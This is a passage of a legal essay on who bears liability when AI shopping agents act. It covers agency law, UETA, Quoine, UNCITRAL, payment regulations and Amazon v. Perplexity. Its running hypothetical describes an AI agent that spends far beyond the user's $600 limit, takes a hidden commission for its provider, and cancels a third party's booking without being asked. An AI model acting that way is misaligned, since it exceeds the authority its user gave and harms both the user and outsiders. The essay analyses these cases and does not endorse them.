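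Chang's argument about *Loper Bright* is stronger. The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024 and withdrew its guidance on AI hiring the next year. This change of position should make little difference to the agent theory, although some lawyers expected the theory to fail once the guidance was gone. The theory rests on the word "agent" in the statute, and under *Darden*, a 1992 Supreme Court decision, an undefined term of that kind keeps its common-law meaning.

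Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have similarly defined an employer's agent to include anyone who performs a function traditionally exercised by the employer, including through an automated decision system. Chang treats the agreement between Judge Lin, the California regulators and Mobley's lawyers as strong evidence that the theory is sound. The agreement seems to be weaker evidence than that, because the regulators finalized their text after Lin's ruling and Mobley's lawyers were arguing for their client. California's definition still matters because it is law there.

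Workday's best reply is factual. It told the court in 2025 that it sells a product, much like Microsoft Word, which customers "use how they choose", and does not perform a service for them. It said that it cannot see customers' job postings or applications, and that customers decide which features to enable, can read every application, and can ignore whatever the AI features produce. Customers can also set the software to reject some applicants automatically, such as anyone unwilling to relocate, but it then follows the customer's rule without using AI. If the evidence supports this account, Workday is in the same position as the spreadsheet maker. In November 2026 Workday added that recruiters and managers at each employer make the decisions, so a court could only judge agency one job at a time.

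That last argument is strongest for features that rank candidates and leave the rejecting to a recruiter. Chang would say that if recruiters almost never depart from the rankings, the supplier has in effect made the decision, and the recruiter's formal last word should not protect the supplier. Plaintiffs could point to a supplier's marketing about how much reviewing time its product saves, or to statistics showing that nobody below a certain score gets an interview. This is a sensible test, but it makes the supplier's legal status depend on how its customers' staff use the rankings, which the supplier may not know and which may differ from one office to the next. It also gives Workday's job-by-job objection some force.

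### From employers to one traveler

Chang's essay is about hiring and does not extend the theory to consumers, but the delegation part would carry over easily. People traditionally book their own trips, and an AI agent that picks a flight and pays for it has more influence over the decision than software that ranks résumés. The table compares Chang's views on hiring software with the most similar travel bookings.

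| Hiring software | Is the supplier a legal agent, according to Chang? | A comparable travel booking |
|---|---|---|
| Stores candidates' details without scoring them | No | A website lists fares and the user picks one |
| Ranks candidates for a recruiter to review | Only if recruiters nearly always follow the ranking | An AI agent recommends a fare and waits for approval |
| Rejects candidates before any person looks | Yes | An AI agent buys the fare itself |
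| Runs on a freely downloadable model that the employer operates | The model's publisher is not | A user runs an AI agent on their own computer with a downloaded model |

An approval step could therefore change the provider's legal position. Chang compares this situation to *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in which a journalist asked ChatGPT a question, read the answer and realized within about an hour and a half that it was false. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. In Chang's terms, the journalist still made the decision. A traveler who sees a $4,800 fare and presses "confirm" seems to be in much the same position, unless the screen leads people to confirm without reading.

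Serving millions of customers is less of an obstacle to being each one's agent than it may seem. Workday supplies more than 11,500 organizations, and a human travel agency can act for thousands of clients on standard terms. Bargaining power is a bigger difference. An employer can configure Workday's product and may be able to negotiate the contract, while a consumer clicks "accept" and cannot audit anything. But the consumer can tell the AI agent to stop or to look for a cheaper flight while it works, and the Restatement treats a right to give instructions along the way as a mark of agency. No employee of the provider reads those instructions, but if the company does the job through the software, an instruction to the software is presumably an instruction to the company.

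The provider also has to agree to act for the user, and it will probably say, as Workday does, that it merely supplies a product. A sentence in its terms of service saying so would not settle the question, because under the Restatement the facts of a relationship matter more than the label the parties give it. Relevant facts would include whether the provider runs the AI agent on its own servers, whether it advertises that it will book for the user, and who pays it. A provider that earns money on each completed sale looks more like a travel agency than the maker of a word processor, but it may also look as if it is working for the airline.

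Mobley needs the word "agent" only to bring Workday under laws that already forbid discrimination and let applicants sue for it. No similar law gives strangers a claim against "any agent" of a traveler. Outside such a statute, calling the provider a legal agent mainly helps the customer, because a legal agent's special duties run to its principal. In Mobley's case, the customers are the employers, not the applicants who are suing.

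### Mara's provider

Mara's case for treating the provider as her legal agent is reasonable, though untested. She handed over the whole job of choosing and buying a flight, and nobody asked her to approve the fare. The model developer is much less likely to be her agent, since it dealt with the provider and never agreed to act for her.

If the provider was her legal agent, the $600 limit bound the provider itself, and it would owe her about $4,200 if she took the flight, just as a human travel agent would. Whether she must pay the airline in the meantime is a matter of contract. If the provider was only a toolmaker, she bears the loss unless she has some other claim against it.

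Like Mobley, the band is an outsider harmed by someone else's software, but it cannot rely on the statute Mobley used. Any company is liable for its own torts whether or not it is somebody's legal agent, so the theory does not help the band recover its $20,000. It could make things slightly worse for Mara, because principals are sometimes liable for the wrongs of their legal agents. That risk looks small because, as Chang notes, such vicarious liability usually requires a right to control the manner and means of the work, and Mara had no say in how the provider's system operated.

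The theory matters most for the $90 commission, which the provider would have to hand over unless Mara had agreed to it. Her complaint partly resembles Lin's example of the biased screening tool, whose supplier also had a purpose the customer didn't know about. Lin could read a civil rights statute broadly to make sure someone was held responsible, but a judge hearing Mara's claim would first have to find that the provider had agreed to act for her.

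## Is the user bound by what the AI agent agrees to?

The airline can keep Mara's $4,800 if she has a contract at that price, whatever she can recover from the provider. She can have a contract even if the AI isn't legally her agent, because people can make contracts through machines. For more than 25 years, American statutes have covered software that buys and sells by itself. Under those statutes, an order can bind a buyer who never read it, but it is less clear whether an order binds a buyer who had ruled it out.

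### Contracts that no person reviews

The main American text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model statute for states to enact. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages "without review or action by an individual". An AI agent that books flights easily fits this definition, as does an online bookshop's checkout system, one of the drafters' examples.

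The drafters treat an electronic agent as a tool, not a legal agent, and hold whoever uses it responsible for the results because a tool "has no independent volition of its own". They also wrote in their official comments that software might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or saw the resulting terms. Mara therefore can't escape the price or the no-refund condition merely because she never saw them. The drafters wanted to defeat the argument that a contract needs human intention at the moment of agreement. In their view, the intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". In their example, a carmaker's computer orders parts automatically, and the carmaker's own settings determine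 when an order goes out. Mara, by contrast, used an AI agent that other companies had programmed.

Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic order belongs to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters include acts of the person's electronic agent. Their examples are an employee who places an order "pursuant to authority" and a computer that orders goods when inventory data fall "within particular parameters". Neither example quite fits Mara's case, because her AI agent went outside the only price parameter she gave it. The drafters also left attribution, or deciding whose act it was, to law outside UETA. But they wrote in their introduction that a machine's actions will bind its user whether or not a human reviewed the transaction, and a court would probably follow that statement.

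Federal law has the same gap. The E-SIGN Act of 2000 (*Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, 2010) prevents anyone from challenging a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". It does not explain when an action is attributable. A judge must therefore turn to state law, usually UETA, which leaves the question to the general law. The court can then treat the AI agent as Mara's instrument, which makes her responsible for the $4,800, or apply by analogy the limits on a human agent's authority.

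### An error with no chance to correct it

Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo a transaction if she makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent and the system gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The standard case is a shopper who types 1,000 when she means 100. She must promptly notify the seller, follow its reasonable instructions for returning what she received, and not have benefited from what she received. A seller can avoid having transactions undone this way by showing a confirmation screen, but it can't remove the protection through its contract terms.

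This UETA protection doesn't help Mara because it covers only errors that individuals make. The drafters' comments classify a mistake by an electronic agent as a system error, which usually falls under the general law of mistake. Even if Mara had accidentally typed $6,000 instead of $600, she would have made the error in an instruction to her own AI agent, not in dealing with the airline's system. The airline may well have shown a confirmation page with the price, but only the AI agent would have seen it.

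### What has Mara told the airline?

If a court borrows the limits that apply to human agents, Mara's $600 cap rules out actual authority, so the airline must show apparent authority. Under section 2.03 of the Restatement of Agency, apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal because of the principal's own words or conduct. A legal agent cannot create it just by claiming to have permission. The rule protects sellers from limits they cannot see, so it can bind a client to a deal even when her human travel agent ignored her budget.

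Mara never contacted the airline, so it is hard to identify what she communicated to it. She gave her name and card details to the provider's software, and the airline received both with the order. The airline could argue that anyone who gives a buyer a working card is telling sellers that the buyer may use it. That seems a fair argument, and the $4,800 fare may not weaken it much, because airlines sell tickets at that price every day.

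The airline may also have had no belief about the agent's authority. Many AI agents don't identify themselves to the websites they use, so the airline's system may have treated the order as coming from Mara herself. A seller that didn't know there was a representative would have difficulty showing that it relied on the representative's apparent authority. The airline would do better to argue that the order was Mara's own, placed with a tool. Apparent authority will probably matter more once AI agents routinely identify themselves, though a seller that knows it is dealing with one may also have more reason to ask about the limits of its authority.

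Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to look at what the consumer delegated, whether her setup and use of the AI agent gave sellers something to rely on, and what disclosures and confirmations the process included. It wrote in June 2026 that none of this was settled. The airline would also have a better case if the AI agent had already bought several expensive tickets from it and Mara had paid without complaint.

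What Mara does after the purchase may matter more than any of this. Under the doctrine of ratification, a principal who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorized act can become bound by it. If she sees the charge and takes the flight anyway, she will probably owe the airline the full fare. To keep her argument that she never agreed to the price, she should object promptly and not use the ticket.

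### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Even if the AI agent formed a contract for Mara, she could try to undo it for mistake. The leading case on mistake in contracts between computer programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the orders that kept its market active. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those orders, so the program lost access to prices on other exchanges. As a result, on April 19 the exchange's systems calculated that two customers who had borrowed the cryptocurrency Ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought Ether for them at the best price on offer.

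The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose software also ran without supervision. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had programmed in a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin per Ether so that the software could keep working when it found too few orders to calculate a price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 Ether at 9.99999 or 10 Bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 Bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

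Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid for unilateral mistake, meaning a mistake by one party that the other knows about. According to Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020), Quoine had to show that the two customers were mistaken about a fundamental term. It also had to show that B2C2 actually knew about the mistake or, under a more flexible version of the rule, ought to have known.

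The programs that made the trades couldn't know anything in the relevant sense, so the court considered what the programmer knew. B2C2's software was deterministic: the same input always produced the same output, so it could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains that a court asks whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of that. The court considers the whole period from the programming until the contract is formed, whereas the trial judge had considered only what Boonen thought when he wrote the software. The majority found no mistake that could undo the trades, so Quoine was liable for breach of contract.

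In Mara's case, the airline is in B2C2's position. The people who set its fares had no reason to think that only a mistaken buyer would pay $4,800. If B2C2 could keep the proceeds of trades at 250 times the market rate, the airline can probably keep a fare that is eight times one customer's private limit.

American law makes it slightly easier for Mara to escape the contract, but she probably still can't. UETA's comments rely on the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, under which a party can escape a contract because of her own mistake if the other side had reason to know of it and she did not bear the risk. The airline had no reason to know of Mara's mistake. A court might also decide that a user who lets software buy things unsupervised accepts the risk that it will buy badly. Mara's mistake was also about what her AI agent would do. She had no mistaken belief about this fare, because she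 didn't know it existed.

*Quoine* is harder to apply when nobody programmed the particular choice. Suppose the airline sold seats through an AI agent that negotiated prices. The agent inferred from the replies of Mara's software that the software would accept almost any price, and charged $4,800 for a seat it would have sold to anyone else for $500. No programmer chose that price or knew about Mara. If a court asked only what the programmer knew, the airline could keep the money because its software was less predictable than B2C2's, which would be a strange reason to favor the airline.

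The court need not go that far, since the majority considered it significant that B2C2's software was deterministic. The longer period for assessing knowledge would help in some cases. If the airline's staff had seen the AI agent overcharge other customers' software, they would have known about the problem before Mara's contract was formed. If no one was watching, a court would need a different test, such as what a reasonable person who saw the whole exchange would have realized.

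### A rule for unexpected purchases

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has drafted a rule that depends less on anyone's actual knowledge. In July 2024 it adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it later published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law has no force until a country enacts it. The text expressly covers systems that are not deterministic. Its drafters considered a general rule for determining a person's state of mind from the design and use of a system, but left that to judges.

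Article 7 first applies any attribution procedure the parties have agreed on. Without one, it attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome alone does not prevent this. The guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited. These factors conflict in Mara's case, because she set the task and received the ticket, while the provider controlled most of the AI agent's operation and earned $90. But Mara's purpose was to buy a flight, so the purchase would probably be attributed to her. Unlike UETA's drafters, UNCITRAL's assumed that users often rely on another company's system and have little control over it. They did not affect any claim Mara has against that company.

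Article 8, which countries can choose to leave out, would prevent the other party from relying on an AI agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Mara can probably show that she could not reasonably have expected a $4,800 purchase after setting a $600 limit. The provider may have warned her that its AI agent makes mistakes, but according to the guide, users may not understand information about how a system works. She would have more trouble showing that the airline knew, or should have known, that she did not expect the purchase, because it received only an ordinary order for a fare it had advertised. *AI Agents and the Law* mentions a similar case, in which a shopping bot bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. The store may have no way to tell the bot's mistake from an order by a customer willing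 to pay that price.

New payment technology could change what sellers know. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that helps merchants handle payment disputes, describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which creates signed records of what a user authorized. If Mara's order had arrived with a $600 limit that the airline's system could read, the airline could hardly claim it had no reason to know about the mistake. Its argument for apparent authority would fail too, because it could not reasonably believe she had approved $4,800. But Article 8 lets the parties agree otherwise, so an airline might try to write terms that make customers responsible for whatever their software orders.

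The model law also covers actions that end a contract, such as cancelling the band's booking. The travel company received the cancellation through a valid login and, like the airline, had no obvious reason to suspect a mistake. If the company can rely on the cancellation, the band cannot demand its booking back and would have to seek compensation for its $20,000 loss from someone else.

### Getting the money back from the bank

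Mara can also ask her bank or card company to reverse the payment. That dispute is separate from the one with the airline, and winning it would not necessarily end the contract. American law limits consumers' losses from "unauthorized" payments, but the test depends on how they paid. The table draws on Chargeflow's account of the rules.

| | Debit card or bank transfer | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
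| Federal rule | Regulation E | Regulation Z |
| When a payment is unauthorized | Someone else made it without actual authority, and the consumer did not benefit | Someone else made it without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder did not benefit |
| The most a consumer can lose | $50 if she reports it within two business days and up to $500 after that, with no limit on later transfers if she misses a 60-day deadline | $50 |
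| Mara's $4,800 | Very probably hers to pay | Probably hers to pay, but she has a better argument |

Liability under Regulation E generally depends on actual authority, and Mara's AI agent had none to spend $4,800, but there is an exception when the consumer gave the agent access herself. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, gives the example of a consumer who lets a family member or co-worker use her card. She is fully liable if that person spends more than she allowed, until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use the card. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) describes a resulting presumption that when a consumer gives an agent her credentials to make payments, the payments count as authorized even if the agent exceeds her instructions. If Mara called her bank after seeing the $4,800 charge, she would be protected only against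 later charges by the agent.

It is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a person to whom a consumer has given her card. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, says it is uncertain how the existing rules apply to payments by AI agents. But this uncertainty probably does not help Mara. If the AI agent is only a tool, she made the payment herself. If the provider made the payment, she gave her card details to the provider, which is a legal person.

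Banks must also correct an "incorrect" transfer, as Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) points out. Mara could argue that $4,800 was the wrong amount, but her bank sent exactly what the order specified. She would have a much stronger claim if a criminal had stolen her card details from the AI agent, because the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat transfers made with stolen credentials as unauthorized. The transfer would be harder to classify if a fraudulent website had tricked the AI agent into overpaying, because Mara willingly gave the agent her card details and the criminal may never have had them.

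The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) argues that consumers would lose dispute rights they have for other electronic purchases, and asks the CFPB to update Regulation E. The paper is right that the current rule is harsh on someone in Mara's position. But if the CFPB did so, banks would have to pay for mistakes they could neither see nor prevent, unless the new rule let them recover the money from the provider. Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026.

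Apparent authority matters again if Mara paid by credit card. Goodwin thinks the wording of Regulation Z is arguably broad enough to cover an agent that exceeds its instructions. Mara could reply that she never communicated anything to the airline. She would also have to give up the ticket, since a cardholder who benefits from a purchase can't call it unauthorized. If she succeeded, she would lose at most $50, and the card company and the airline would have to settle who bears the rest of the loss. Credit card law also lets buyers dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, but the airline supplied exactly the ticket the AI agent ordered.

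According to Chargeflow, the October 24, 2026 edition of Visa's rules makes the cardholder responsible for any actions taken by an "Agentic Payment Provider", a company whose AI agent pays with Visa credentials. The rules also require the AI agent to use only criteria the cardholder has set. If Mara's provider is part of this program, it broke the rules by buying the $4,800 fare, but under those rules she still has to pay for it. Visa can disqualify the provider, but it has not created a new procedure for customers to dispute such purchases. However, a card network cannot cancel rights that federal law gives consumers, so the $50 cap would apply if a court found the purchase unauthorized. Mastercard has published principles that call for clear user intent and AI agents that merchants can verify, but they don't specify who is liable.

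Some products avoid the issue by requiring the user's approval. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched for some American subscribers in November 2026, makes users confirm each payment with a biometric check such as a face scan. Such a check would probably have stopped Mara's purchase.

### Court cases and reform

Chargeflow reports that no law in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom was written for purchases by AI agents. The most prominent shopping case of 2026, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, is about access to a website, not whether a purchase is binding. On March 9 a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet from logging into customers' Amazon accounts. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that the judge found Comet probably had access "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The case is on appeal. If the ruling stands, a store can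 refuse an AI agent access even when the user has authorized it to buy there.

Governments differ on whether they need new rules. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that it was not the time for new laws on AI agents. The UK Treasury has consulted on whether to change the rules on consent and liability for payments that AI agents make, but had published no response by mid-November. In 2025, the European Law Institute, a private body that drafts model rules, adopted a set for digital assistants in consumer contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that businesses could put in their own contracts.

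The European Commission made the most specific proposal on November 11, 2026. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes it as a regulation that would replace a directive on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty obligations. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it. Article 26, as Chargeflow summarizes it, would require the provider of a shopping agent to let the consumer choose whether to confirm every contract, only some, such as those above a certain price, or none. If the provider is paid for proposing a contract, it would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation whichever setting she chose.

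That rule on payments could have prevented two of the losses in Mara's case. Her provider would have had to tell her about the $90 commission and ask her to confirm the booking, which would have given her a chance to notice the $4,800 fare. In cases the Commission leads, a provider that ignored the rule could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. But Mara might still owe the airline, because the proposal leaves the validity of the contract to national law.

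## When does the AI agent's act count as the user's own?

Contract law treats Mara's order as her own largely because it treats the AI agent as her tool, much as it would a fax machine. The idea applies well beyond contracts. Someone who breaks a window with a hammer, for example, has broken it themselves. A court only has to identify the person who used the tool.

With an AI agent, that person can be hard to identify. A customer who rents a car drives it herself, while a taxi passenger names the destination and someone else drives. Mara's position resembles both. She set the task, but the provider's system worked out each step, possibly on the provider's own computers. The act could count as hers, the provider's, or both.

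*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading American case on this question. An injunction of March 9, 2026 barred Perplexity's Comet browser from customers' Amazon accounts. On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, overturned it on the ground that the user, not Perplexity, was entering Amazon's site.

### How Comet shops

Like most browsers, Perplexity's Comet runs on the user's own computer. It has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) gives the court's account of how the Assistant works. After the browser fetches and displays a page from Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots and the user's request to Perplexity's servers. The servers analyze them and send back the next step, which the Assistant carries out in the browser. Perplexity's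 servers therefore determine the steps, but only the user's computer exchanges data with Amazon. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity told customers that their Amazon login details stay on their devices.

Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) reports that before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a user-agent string, the label software uses to identify itself to a website, which would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant. Amazon tried other technical blocks, sent a cease-and-desist letter, and then sued in November 2025. It said it was worried about the security of customer accounts and a worse shopping experience. Perplexity thought Amazon was more worried about shoppers seeing fewer ads.

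Perplexity described its product differently in public and in court. In a blog post that CX Dive quotes, it accused Amazon of opposing people's right "to have an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf". At the appeal hearing in June 2026, it compared a request to Comet with a search in Safari or Chrome. The browser comparison is much more useful to a defendant, because an employee is a separate person who might need the store's permission to enter, while a browser is not generally thought to need permission of its own.

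### The March injunction

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The CFAA is a criminal law that also lets some victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorization, or exceeded its authorization, and obtained information. It also had to show at least $5,000 in damages.

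Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can issue before trial if the claimant will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. Judge Maxine Chesney called the case close but granted the order. She found that Perplexity had the users' permission to enter their accounts, but not Amazon's.

Her ruling built on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a service that used people's Facebook logins with their consent and caused messages to go out on Facebook. It carried on after Facebook told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains the court's holding that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have handed over their passwords, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter breaks the CFAA. No court had previously applied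 that holding to AI agents.

Judge Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its shopping agent off Amazon and destroy the data it had collected. The ban never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it in March (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). The court then considered the appeal.

### Who enters the website?

The appeal judges sounded skeptical of Perplexity at the hearing, but they ruled in its favor. Chesney had focused on the statute's authorization requirement and whose permission counted. The appeal panel started with the access requirement and considered who had accessed the system. If Perplexity had not accessed it, Perplexity did not need permission.

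The judges understood "access" as gaining entry to a computer system. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so Perplexity had not gained entry that way. Amazon argued that the servers were not passive, since they directed the Assistant through password-protected pages, but the court held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions do not "by themselves" amount to entry.

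The judges also rejected the possibility that the Assistant itself was the intruder. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. Federal law defines that word to include individuals, companies and other associations, and the judges added a dictionary definition, "the person who". They wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They concluded that the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

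Under the definition of "whoever", software cannot commit the offense, but a company such as Perplexity can, including by using software as a tool to break into a computer. The court therefore needed a further reason to conclude that the user, rather than Perplexity, was using the tool, and it relied mainly on the path the data took.

Chesney's precedent, *Power Ventures*, was not an obstacle, because the court there had focused on authorization and assumed, without much analysis, that the company had accessed Facebook's servers. The judges found a closer comparison in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 case about a browser extension. The extension passively collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer, and the court held that this was not access. Comet's Assistant does much more than the extension did, but in both cases the company's servers had no direct contact with the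 platform's, and the Ninth Circuit treated that as decisive.

The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The CFAA uses the same words for criminal and civil cases, so the rule also protects a company in a civil suit. The judges worried that a ruling for Amazon could make ordinary users criminals for helping Perplexity gain access.

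The court's treatment of the California statute is less convincing. The statute covers a person who causes access as well as one who gains it, and a company whose servers determine each step inside the store has arguably helped cause the access. The court accepted that the California law is broader but held that the two claims "rise and fall together" because the user was the person responsible under that law too.

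### An order for paper towels

Amazon asked for a rehearing on August 18. In its best example, described in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, a user types "order paper towels" without naming a store, and Perplexity's system picks Amazon, presents the user's stored login and clicks through the protected pages. Amazon argued that such a user never chose to visit Amazon, and that "Perplexity made all the decisions".

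This argument is good on who chose the store but weaker on who entered it, since the user installed the browser, logged in to Amazon and left the Assistant free to shop. But the location of the computer cannot be enough by itself to make the access the user's. If a criminal infects someone's laptop and uses it to attack a bank, the attack comes from the owner's machine, but nobody would say the owner accessed the bank. The user's direction must also count, and the user directs less as the AI agent makes more of the choices. The same issue arose in *Mobley v. Workday*, where the judge let the claim proceed because employers had allegedly handed the decision itself to the supplier's software.

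According to HaystackID, the Ninth Circuit recognized that more autonomous designs could present different facts. Ropes & Gray adds that the result may also differ for an AI agent that contacts a website's servers directly rather than through the user's device. Many agents run on the provider's servers and open websites from there.

| Request and design | Whose computer contacts the store | Who accesses it under the CFAA |
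|---|---|---|
| The user names the store, and the AI agent works in the user's browser | The user's | The user, on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning |
| The user names only the product, and the AI agent works in the user's browser | The user's | Probably the user, though Amazon's objection is stronger |
| The user names the store, and the AI agent runs on the provider's servers | The provider's | Unsettled, with a real risk for the provider |
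| The user names only the product, and the AI agent runs on the provider's servers | The provider's | Unsettled, and the provider has the weakest defense |

Looking at which machine connected to which makes some sense for a law against breaking into computers, but it would be an odd general test of responsibility. Two users could type the same request, get the same wrong purchase and lose the same amount, yet whether the purchase counted as the user's own act would depend on where the provider chose to run its software. Providers could also design their products around such a test.

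Courts have not always given the hardware this much weight. In comments added to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman recalls the *Cablevision* copyright case, about a company that offered remote video recording. The court held that because customers pressed the button, they made the recordings. By that reasoning, a user who tells an AI agent to buy a named product from a named store might be the one acting, even if the provider's servers do everything else.

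Goldman also cites *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, which points the other way. As he understands the unclear facts, RMG gave ticket brokers software for grabbing scarce tickets, and the brokers operated it. RMG also relayed their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman thinks the Perplexity ruling could be consistent with both cases if a provider becomes the legally relevant actor once its help crosses some line. But he calls that line "undefined and currently invisible", and expects it to produce inconsistent rulings and high defense costs.

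In *Persona Ex Machina*, Mejia (2025) argues that the more independent machines become, the less their acts can count as those of their owners and users. That may be right, but the user could still be liable for those acts, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for its bite even though the bite is not the owner's act. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* raises the comparison with animals for more autonomous systems, though it favors treating AI as a tool and applying product liability.

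### What the ruling left open

On the evidence available before trial, the Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to prove access under two computer-crime statutes. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote. They expressly did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the Assistant's actions. They added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

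A contract claim can succeed even when a hacking claim fails. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data from a website was not unauthorized access under the CFAA. Ropes & Gray note that the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Amazon could also try tort claims such as trespass to chattels (interference with property, here Amazon's servers) or tortious interference, which can cover persuading customers to break their contracts.

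On September 10, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relied on contract law instead of hacking law, Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If that statement was about which computers contacted Amazon, and Amazon can prove it was false, the August ruling rests on a mistaken account of the product.

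In the same week, Amazon blocked Muse, an AI agent from Meta. Users who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that an unauthorized AI agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. An Amazon spokesperson compared AI agents to online travel agencies, which she said have to respect an airline's decision not to take part. On that view, Mara's airline could turn her AI agent away even though she was entitled to buy a ticket herself.

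### Does protecting the provider expose the user?

Supporters of the August ruling mostly welcome its effect on the CFAA. McCarthy had called Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to AI agents, and thinks the Ninth Circuit replaced a bad precedent with a better one. In its response to the ruling, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief for Perplexity, considers the result legally and technically correct because users operate the tool. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had also urged the court to reject Amazon's broader interpretation of the laws.

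But if the user is the one entering the website, the website's complaint may be against her. Goldman asks whether Amazon could sue Perplexity's users under the CFAA or on other grounds. The CFAA risk seems small for someone shopping through her own account, since Amazon lets her log in. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person does not exceed authorized access merely by using permitted information for an improper purpose. The risk would grow if Amazon closed her account and she kept getting in through an AI agent.

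Breach of contract is a more realistic worry, because customers accept the store's terms and may not know they forbid AI agents. Amazon would have little reason to sue a shopper over paper towels, but it could close her account. Goldman doubts there is an easy answer. He thinks it would be bad if people had to research their permission to use every site they visit, but he also sees why the law might back a store that has clearly refused AI agents, since server operators need some power to keep out hostile traffic.

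A court could reduce the problem by holding more than one person responsible for the same act. The CFAA question pushed the judges toward choosing between Perplexity and the user, partly because they feared that a finding against Perplexity would make the user its accomplice. Courts have less need to choose in tort law, where they can hold both a driver and the garage that fitted bad brakes liable for the same crash.

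### Did Mara cancel the band's booking?

If Mara's AI agent worked in her browser, then under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning she would be the person who accessed the travel account. That does not harm her, because she shares the account and was entitled to log in. If the provider's servers logged in with her password, the provider may have accessed the account too.

Entering an account is a different act from cancelling something inside it. Mara asked for a flight and never mentioned the band's booking, which the provider's system cancelled on its own. She therefore has a stronger argument that the act was not hers than Amazon's shopper, who wanted the paper towels. A court that applied the tool category strictly would still say that Mara cancelled the booking, much as someone who hits the wrong key has deleted a file.

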